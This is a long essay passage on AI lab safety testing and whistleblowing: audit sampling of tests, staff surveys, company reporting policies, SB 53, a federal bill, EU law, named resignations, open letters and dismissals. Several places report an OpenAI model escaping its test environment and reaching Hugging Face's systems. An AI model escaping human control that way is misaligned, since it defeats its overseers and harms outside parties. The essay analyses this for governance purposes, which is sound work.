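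Suppose that a team runs 40 tests, and independent colleagues then repeat five of them, chosen at random. Each test has a one-in-eight chance of being repeated. In the worked example, with a penalty worth 40 hours, that chance was just enough to persuade the researcher to run the 24-hour test. If each repeat also takes 24 hours, five repeats take 120 hours, or three working days for five people, while repeating all 40 would take 960 hours. A team that had skipped four of its tests would have about a 43% chance of being caught. Three days is a real delay, but it is short compared with the months that OpenAI once allowed for testing.

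The repeated tests have to be at least as thorough as the originals, or weak original tests will pass the check. Someone also has to choose the sample honestly, and the team must not learn in advance which tests are in it. If results go automatically to a store that the testers can't edit, nobody has to be trusted to copy them correctly, and embarrassing results are much harder to delete.

But people still decide what goes into the store. One complaint about OpenAI in 2025 was that it had tested earlier versions of its models and not the versions it released. In a case like that, the records could be complete and the tests thorough, and a sample of five would match the originals. To catch the problem, the reviewer would have to ask which version the team had tested, and would most likely ask only if somebody on the team had mentioned it.

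## Protected reporting inside and outside the company

Protected reporting means the channels and laws that let staff report safety problems without punishment. For example, a tester may know that the team tested an earlier version of a model than the one it is about to release. This knowledge is useful only if the tester reports it, which could delay the launch, annoy a manager or end the tester's career. For protected reporting to work, the tester has to recognize the problem, decide that it is serious and choose whom to tell. Somebody then has to investigate and act, and the tester has to be able to keep working there or find another job.

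### Judging whether a problem is serious

Nathan Labenz, a podcast host, helped OpenAI look for faults in GPT-4 in 2022, before its release. He thought the testing project was too small and the safeguards did not work. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, he recalls that OpenAI would not tell him whether it had a launch date or a standard the model had to meet first. He consulted friends, took his concerns to the board and lost his place in the project. Soon afterwards, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model and better controls than he had seen, and he realised that the situation was much better than he had thought.

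Labenz was partly wrong, and OpenAI's secrecy was partly to blame. That doesn't mean he should have kept quiet, because a model may be released before a tester has complete information. He had less to lose than an employee, since he didn't depend on OpenAI for income and held no shares in it.

Many lab employees have similar doubts. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), described the early results of its first survey of lab staff in the same 2025 interview. Roughly half of respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge risks. One worried about turning minor issues into major crises.

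AIWI sent people a separate survey link for each company, partly through its own network, and later added an open call. It collected no names or contact details. Koch gave the results as percentages, so it is unclear how many people answered. None of the respondents was confident that the government would understand a report and act on it, which suggests that the number was small. If 90% of all lab staff lacked this confidence, a random sample of 20 people would be unanimous about 12% of the time, and a sample of 100 almost never. The sample wasn't random, however. People who know a whistleblower organisation have probably thought about reporting more than their colleagues, so staff as a whole may know even less about how to do it.

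AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets employees ask independent experts questions anonymously, without sharing confidential information or naming their employer. This could help a tester who doesn't know whether a result is alarming or routine, but it will help less when the answer depends on confidential details.

### Choosing whom to tell

An employee can report a problem inside the company, to a regulator or to the public, and most start inside. A 2021 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), cited in AIWI's *AI Companies*, found that three-quarters of the people the SEC rewarded for information had first tried to resolve the matter within their organisation. Lab staff will probably do the same, so a report can get lost in a weak internal channel before any regulator hears of it.

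But 55% of AIWI's respondents did not know that their company had a reporting policy, or did not know where to find it. Most had received no training. One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure, and a former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had attended training on it. If that is true, employees who attend to learn their rights risk looking as if they are preparing a complaint.

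Some respondents weren't sure whether they were allowed to go to the board. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and some thought a journalist was their only option. This matters because the order in which employees tell different people can affect their rights. As Koch recalls the SEC's rules, for example, someone who goes public first may lose the chance of a reward.

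If doubting one's own judgement and not knowing the policy are unrelated, and either is enough to stop a report, only about 22 of every 100 people who noticed something serious would report it (100 × 0.5 × 0.45). The true figure is probably higher, since people can tell a manager without having read any policy. The estimate is rough because the survey measured people's doubts and their knowledge of the policy but did not count abandoned reports.

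AIWI has since started a second survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers which concerns people might raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. Respondents don't have to name their employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI includes questions that only an insider should be able to answer and removes contradictory responses. It has promised a report but does not seem to have published any results yet.

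### What the companies promise

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked them about their reporting policies. Four companies gave detailed answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025):

| Company | Covers safety concerns that break no law or policy? | Allows anonymous reports? | Protects reports to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
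| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, broadly |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, broadly |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, broadly |
| xAI | No, only violations of law | Yes, but with no specified technical protection | Only to a competent regulator |

These are the companies' own descriptions, and some are generous. The question about reporting to outsiders covered journalists and civil society groups as well as regulators. OpenAI chose the most protective answer, but added a note that its policy specifically protects reports to government agencies that enforce laws. An OpenAI employee who relied on the table and contacted a newspaper might not be protected.

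All four companies said that their investigators could look into senior managers and hire outside experts without asking permission. They differed more on how quickly they would respond to a report. OpenAI and xAI had set no deadlines. Google DeepMind said that it acknowledged reports within seven days, gave an update within 30 and reached an outcome within 90, and that staff could go to a regulator if it missed these deadlines. This is much better than having no deadlines, but a tester with five days left before a launch would need an answer much sooner than 90 days.

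Who reads the report also matters. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any dispute over the complaint. A lawyer in that position may see the tester's report first as a liability and only then as a warning about the model.

Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 25% for its speak-up culture in their 2025 evaluation of safety frameworks. Under OpenAI's framework, staff could report violations through a separate policy, but the framework did not guarantee anonymity or freedom from retaliation. The separate policy allows anonymous reports, so the score is a little harsh on OpenAI's overall system. But California law now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a promise may be easier to enforce if it is in the framework.

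OpenAI published its reporting policy in 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. Anthropic's policy was still private in November 2025, but the company then announced plans to publish it. The Information reports that OpenAI updated its policy in 2026 after Anthropic took similar steps. Google called its policy public because anyone can read its code of conduct, but AIWI's ratings list Google DeepMind's policy as unpublished. xAI told the institute its policy was private.

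None of the companies in the same ratings published how many reports it had received, what came of them or how many of the people who made them had since left. These figures would be more informative than the policies, though a low number of reports is not necessarily a good sign. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies, in which companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines. Staff at those companies may have trusted the system enough to report problems early, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid fines for other reasons.

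### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They wanted companies to set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with the right expertise.

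Whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity because of how they came about. US law generally lets employers and employees agree to whatever terms they like. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that whistleblower laws interfere with this freedom because the public has an interest in having its laws enforced. If a company hasn't broken a law, that justification doesn't apply, however dangerous the company's conduct is.

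The institute gives the example of a model that is very effective at helping someone make a biological weapon once they get around its safeguards. The company knows this from its own tests and releases the model anyway. If the release is legal, California's general whistleblower statute does not protect a tester who warns the government.

Trade secret law has the same gap. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if their purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A tester who describes a danger that breaks no law, in enough detail to be useful, might therefore be sued for disclosing trade secrets as well as fired.

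The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 sets a broader standard. It covers federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. Illinois has a similar rule for all employees in the state. But private companies build most of the leading models, mainly in California, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that protection is generally weaker for private-sector staff.

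During a security test in 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) concludes that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. An escape may break a law once it happens, but the employee would have been reporting a risk before the escape, when a report is most useful.

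### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of this gap. It protects staff in California whose jobs include assessing or managing risk. They can report a "specific and substantial" danger that could lead to a catastrophe if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists, even if the company has broken no law. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), they can report it to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

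A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It must also come from one of four dangers: weapons such as biological ones, cyberattacks by AI, serious crimes that an AI system commits on its own, and AI systems that escape human control. The Institute for Law & AI had pointed out a gap in a similar list in an earlier draft. An employee who reported that a model could give terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives might have had no protection, because the list did not include ordinary bombs.

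Most engineers who train models don't have risk management in their job description, so this part of SB 53 doesn't cover them. But an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects every employee in the state who reports a violation of any law to the government or to the right person in the company. Because SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework, any California employee can now report such a breach and be protected. For example, if a framework promises that the company will test the final version of every model, an engineer can report that it tested an earlier one. A vague promise, such as "appropriate testing", makes a violation much harder to identify, which protects the company from reports by its own staff as well as from fines.

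SB 53 also bans contracts that stop covered staff from making these reports. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on the company's response to a report. These requirements go further than the policies OpenAI and xAI described in 2025. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for a temporary order against it, and recover legal fees if they win. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

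Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The earlier draft covered contractors and all employees of frontier companies, but it set the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final law therefore protects fewer people but covers somewhat smaller disasters.

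### The federal bill and European law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would extend the broader standard for federal employees to AI companies across the United States, so that staff could report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security without having to show that it might be a catastrophe. These are the main differences between the laws:

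| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees in California | Violations of any law | In force |
| SB 53 | California staff who assess or manage risk | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former staff and independent contractors | Substantial and specific dangers, violations of federal AI law and security weaknesses | Pending in Congress |
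| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Staff whose contracts fall under EU law | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Due to apply from August 2026 |

The federal bill has stronger remedies than most state laws. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, employees could get their job back, twice their lost wages and compensation for other damage. Companies could not use employment contracts or forced arbitration to take these rights away. The wait for a court could still be long for someone without a salary. Under the procedure described in National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, employees would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal court and a jury after 180 days.

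Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that even this bill could leave out some evaluators who test models under contract, as well as employees who report violations of state AI law. If so, an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would still have to rely on California's own protections.

Congress has moved slowly. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

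A broader federal package could also displace state law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a House proposal would, for three years, override state rules on how companies build AI models, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress overrode the duty to follow a safety framework, California employees could no longer report a breach of the framework as a violation. Whether staff gained or lost would depend on what the final federal law protected.

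In Europe, the Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, inside the company or to an authority. According to Kodama and Chen, it covers the AI Act from August 2026. The EU's AI Office also has an online reporting tool. Reports under the Directive must also concern a breach of the law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage broad risks, so dangerous conduct is more likely to be illegal. Koch claims to know of a frontier company whose monitoring for misuse was broken for three or four weeks after a major release. He thinks staff could probably report something like this in the EU as a breach of the AI Act, but that it would be harder to find a US law the company had broken.

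Most frontier-lab staff work in California and don't have EU contracts, so the Directive won't help them. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have separately promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives authorities information about serious risks. This promise could cover American staff, but they may have no way to enforce it.

### What happened to people who spoke up

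AIWI has published accounts of six people who reported problems under their own names. Only one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at a company whose main business is frontier models.

| Person and company | What they reported | What followed, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Exit agreements that banned criticism | OpenAI dropped the terms |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Evidence that the company hid harm from its products | Her testimony influenced EU and UK law |
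| Jack Poulson, Google | A secret, censored search engine for China | He resigned, and Google ended the project |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Obstruction of research on AI risks | She lost her job, and Google set up a responsible AI unit |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | An image generator that made violent and sexual pictures | Microsoft changed some safety features |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Safety problems with cars | He won two legal cases but cannot find work |

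All six tried internal channels first, and in every case the company changed something. Three later founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company they reported. Krupski lost a career and received only about £10,000 in compensation.

The tester can't use these cases to estimate how likely a report is to succeed. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, using public sources and without contacting the companies. Reports that change nothing are less likely to become famous, so the way AIWI found its cases partly explains why all of them led to change. The selection could also make reporting look more dangerous than it is, because journalists don't write about a manager who listens to a tester and postpones a launch by two days.

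The other 16 cases involve anonymous sources. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which between one and more than 30 insiders spoke to journalists, mostly about OpenAI and xAI. In one case, a Meta employee gave Reuters an internal document that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. The connection between disclosure and result is clear in this case but weaker in some of the others. French police raided xAI's offices days after the Washington Post published former employees' accounts, but they had probably started planning the raid before then. A few cases, such as one about slow progress on OpenAI's data centres, hardly concern safety.

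Anonymity also has limits. In February 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents. The team gave it news articles to work out which employees had had access to the leaked information. Companies have good reasons to look for leaks, such as catching someone who sold trade secrets, but the same tool can also identify someone who warned of a danger.

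None of the 22 cases involves SB 53's new protections, and there seems to be no other public record of anyone using them. Most of the cases happened before the law took effect, and the anonymous sources went to journalists, but the law doesn't cover disclosures to the press. People may also have used the protections unnoticed, since a confidential report to the Attorney General leaves no public trace. SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish anonymised, aggregate information about such reports every year from 2027, which should give the first official indication of whether people are using the protections.

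### Whether money would help

The best-known evidence on rewards comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010), which examined frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees uncovered more of these frauds than the SEC or the companies' auditors did. Employees also uncovered a larger share in health care than in other industries. The government pays many medical bills, and under the False Claims Act people who expose fraud against it can receive part of the money it recovers.

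This suggests that rewards encourage people to come forward, though health care differs from other industries in other ways too. Fraud leaves a financial loss that a court can measure and share out, but a dangerous model that hasn't yet hurt anyone produces no such sum. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward.

Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, explains that the SEC can pay informants 10–30% of the money collected when the penalties exceed $1 million. These awards totalled only $60 million in the 2025 financial year. A tester could qualify by showing that a lab had misled its investors about safety, but not by showing only that a model was dangerous.

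Even if California copied the SEC's percentages, the rewards would be small for this industry. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would yield a reward of $100,000 to $300,000. To match the $2 million or so that Kokotajlo risked, a 30% reward would need a fine of about $6.7 million. Protecting shares they have already earned and paying their legal costs would probably do more good for well-paid staff. Koch believes Tyler Shultz, who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, had to find about $400,000 for legal costs.

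A reward could also make people doubt a whistleblower's motive, as a bonus for extra testing could with a tester's. A tester who stood to gain $300,000 would be easier to dismiss as greedy than Kokotajlo, who expected to lose money by speaking out.

### Trade secrets and false alarms

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. One company, which it doesn't name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI campaigned for labs to publish their reporting policies.

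The concern about secrets is partly justified. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company learn a rival's methods by hiring one of the rival's engineers. Publishing exactly how a model helps with a biological weapon could also help someone build one. These are reasons not to protect disclosures to competitors or the public. They apply much less to a confidential report to a government office that can store sensitive information securely, and not at all to publishing the reporting policy, which describes a procedure and contains no technical secrets.

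The institute recommends that Congress create such an office or a hotline. Protecting only reports to the government would meet much of the companies' objection. But none of AIWI's respondents was confident that the government would understand a report and act on it. Unless the office employs people who can interpret test results, staff may keep going to journalists, leaving the companies with less control over their secrets than if they had supported a good official channel.

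Mistaken reports also do harm, because an investigation takes up the time of people who could be testing, and a false accusation in the press can damage a careful company. SB 53 and the federal bill both protect people who reasonably believe what they report, even if they are wrong. A stricter rule would be hard to justify because it would mainly deter conscientious people who know they could be mistaken, and about half of staff already doubt their own judgement. A company can prevent many false alarms more easily by answering questions. If OpenAI had told Labenz about its better safeguards, he might have had less to take to the board.

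### Retaliation that is hard to prove

Laws work best against punishments that leave a record, such as dismissal, but even these can be hard to judge. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues note that in the few weeks before, she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor other staff who are thinking of speaking up can tell which account is right.

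Milder punishments are even harder to prove. One AIWI respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using the official channels, rather than dismissal. A manager may give the next interesting project to someone else or stop inviting the tester to meetings, and can nearly always offer another reason, which the manager may even believe. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its policy explicitly bans exclusion from meetings as retaliation; xAI's policy named no specific forms of retaliation. A ban makes it easier to complain, but the tester still has to show why the invitations stopped.

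Statistics could reveal a pattern of retaliation that no single case can prove. AIWI wants companies to publish how many people leave after making a report. Suppose ten people at a lab report problems in a year and three leave, compared with one in ten of their colleagues. Even if reporting made no difference, three or more of the ten would leave about 7% of the time. If five labs pooled their figures and 15 of 50 reporters had left, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. An independent body could collect these numbers without learning anyone's name, and could do the same for pay and promotions, where subtle retaliation is more likely to show up.

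## Refusing work, resigning and organising

A tester whose report has led to no action can carry on, refuse the work, leave the company or look for colleagues who feel the same way. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), called leaving a declining organisation "exit" and trying to change it "voice". Writing to the board and signing an open letter are both voice. Refusing an assignment falls between the two, because the person withdraws from one project but keeps the job and usually has to explain the refusal.

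### How the threat of leaving helps

Managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave. In an invented example, a week's delay to a launch would cost a company $5 million. A researcher asks for the week, and her manager thinks there is a 50% chance that she will resign if he refuses. If losing her would cost $3 million, the expected loss from refusing is $1.5 million, so he launches on time. If four researchers make the same request and each has a 50% chance of resigning, the expected loss is $6 million, so he grants the delay.

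The manager has to believe the threat. If he thinks each of the four has a 10% chance of resigning, because their shares haven't vested or their visas depend on the job, the expected loss from all four is only $1.2 million.

A threat to resign is more believable and more damaging when a rival has offered the researcher a job. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, left for Anthropic to do much the same work. Fortune (2024) took this as a sign that a company's commitment to safety could help it recruit, in a market where experienced researchers had reportedly received pay packages of up to $10 million.

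The clearest demonstration of this power came in November 2023 and had little to do with safety norms. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. Microsoft had offered them jobs, and Altman's return protected the value of their shares, so they risked much less than employees who demand a delay that could lower the share price.

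Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and those who remain complain less. He also pointed out that nobody can fully leave something that affects everyone. Parents can take their child out of a bad school, but they still live among the people it educates. A researcher who fears that AI will escape human control still faces that danger after resigning, which is a good reason to keep speaking out.

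### From two resignations to a mass letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 and published the letter he had sent to colleagues, in which he warned that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that he did not say exactly why he was leaving, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He also described constant pressure on the team "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026).

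Two days later Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay. She had "deep reservations" about the company's advertising plans and thought ChatGPT could manipulate its users. Her complaint was much more specific than Sharma's, so colleagues who agreed with her knew what to ask for. Neither report says how much equity, if any, Hitzig or Sharma lost by resigning, and neither company is known to have changed a policy as a result.

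Far more people spoke up in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies published on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" this development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

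*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), contains 1,134 signatures, of which 267 (24%) are anonymous. The total had risen to more than 1,300 by September. By comparison, The Hill reported that six of the 13 signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter (46%) withheld their names.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask from the evening of the launch, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

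| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These figures are rough, and the staff totals include people who don't work on research. A much larger share of the best-known researchers signed. Those who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree, since many may not have heard of the letter on its first day.

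Both leading companies welcomed the letter. Anthropic supported it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it. OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Employees who sign something their chief executive has signed take little risk. This letter also put little pressure on the employer, because its only request was to the government. The 2024 letter had made demands of the companies, and far fewer people signed it.

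The mild wording also attracted signatories who disagreed with each other. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, who also signed, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" and used phrases such as "emerging risks" to hide the possibility of human extinction. He was probably right that the wording was vague, but a letter that named extinction would have attracted fewer signatures.

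### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". In the full thread, reproduced in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, he urged researchers at the labs to consider calling for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work.

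Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that staff shares only began to vest after six months, so he left without any. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, although he still held shares in OpenAI. *Scoop* doesn't give the value of the shares he lost. Leaving before they vested made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, but it doesn't show that he was right about the danger.

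His complaint was mainly about the industry's direction. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that companies under pressure to race would have to skip steps. Reporting a broken rule internally could not have resolved that concern, and he might have left even if Anthropic was following all its own rules.

Several people who stayed in their jobs then spoke publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but called the risk from present models low. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that companies needed to slow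 down.

Coxon's colleagues had already been saying much the same to one another. One Anthropic employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times. An engineer who thought she was alone in her worry could now see that senior people shared it.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. He explains in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that Coxon's resignation made him want to write about his decision sooner. He believes governments will not find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them.

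By early October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had also left. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. Bloomberg does not report what he gave up financially.

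### Staff groups and the executives' replies

Staff began to organise across companies after the Hugging Face incident, and Coxon's post energised them. A dozen employees told the New York Times about discussions in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six people said staff were urging top executives to pause development. Some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

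Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people who were thinking of leaving to also consider "how to use your leverage in staying". A group like this could, for example, check months later whether a company had kept a promise, which a single letter can't do.

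Altman told employees at a meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower improvement of AI models. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the effort.

Coxon's resignation can't have created the executives' concern about the pace of AI, although it may have brought their announcements forward and made them stronger. Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon's post, but Amodei had said at Davos early in the year that AI was moving too fast, and he had signed the July letter. Altman had spoken publicly in July about the need to slow down as models became more capable.

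The Hugging Face incident may explain both the protests and the executives' response. Coxon said that such incidents had increased his fears. PBS reports that, before he resigned, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some evaluations when they disclosed the summer's break-ins. Nolan attributes the companies' pauses in training partly to growing concern, including the July letter, but reports that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August despite the letter.

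The effect on other employees is easier to establish. Benton directly credits Coxon with the timing of his post, and the people the New York Times interviewed described new appeals to executives after the resignation. The six-week delay to Anthropic's training came two months later, after many other events, so it is much weaker evidence that resignations work.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI confirmed on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company accused them of breaking clear policies on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising safety concerns. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

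The three had pressed for AI systems whose reasoning people could still monitor, and for companies to cooperate to keep it that way. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, describes a leak inquiry in which security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI suspected that they had leaked details of its model designs, and investigators found that some of them had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher. The three said they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

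Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin argues that the separate explanations given to the three look like pretexts, because OpenAI dismissed them all in simultaneous meetings. But one investigation could have found a different breach by each of them. Wang had signed the July letter, but that is unlikely to have been the reason, because OpenAI's chief scientist and head of safety had signed it too.

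Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the case shows how risky it is for staff at different companies to organise together. The safest way to agree on a shared standard is to compare how each company works, but that is the information companies most want to keep secret. The researchers said in their letter that the dismissals had chilled open disagreement about safety at OpenAI. If other staff now avoid talking to outsiders, the dismissals have weakened staff's voice, whether or not OpenAI was right about the leak.

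### Whether to leave or stay

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He argues that safety work inside the labs does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the labs' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also says he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and he suspects that others are doing the same.

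Bengio accepts that researchers have real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that the public doesn't have. As an alternative, he offers LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero needs researchers, so he has an interest in persuading them to leave, but his offer still answers the practical objection that people who want to work on safety need somewhere else to do it.

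The case for staying is that most people will use AI from a few large companies. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* (2024) argues that making a widely used system such as ChatGPT somewhat safer does more good than building a perfectly safe system that nobody uses. It adds that those who stay may have to accept less influence than they once had. Benton describes a related worry among his former colleagues that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

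The answer should depend partly on the person's job at the lab. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure may have slowed that work slightly without weakening safety testing. If a careful tester leaves, the lab loses a safety check. Bengio's advice is therefore more convincing for people in Coxon's position than for testers, unless the testers' work mainly reassures a company that would launch anyway.

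The hope of future influence can also keep someone at a company indefinitely. Hirschman discussed American officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War but stayed in government, where their superiors could tolerate their doubts without changing the policy. A researcher could guard against this by writing down which decision she hopes to influence and what would make her leave, then showing the note to a friend. If the decision goes the wrong way and she finds a new reason to stay, the friend can ask her why her reason changed.

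Benton's move avoids part of the dilemma, because at METR he can examine companies without depending on one for his salary. METR also now has extensive access to Anthropic. But few such jobs exist, and METR can't stop a launch.

### Who fills the empty places

For *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber created a small labour market in a laboratory and measured how much each participant minded acting immorally. Immoral work paid higher wages, and the people who minded it least were the most likely to do it. Labour-market records also showed higher pay in jobs that people perceive as immoral.

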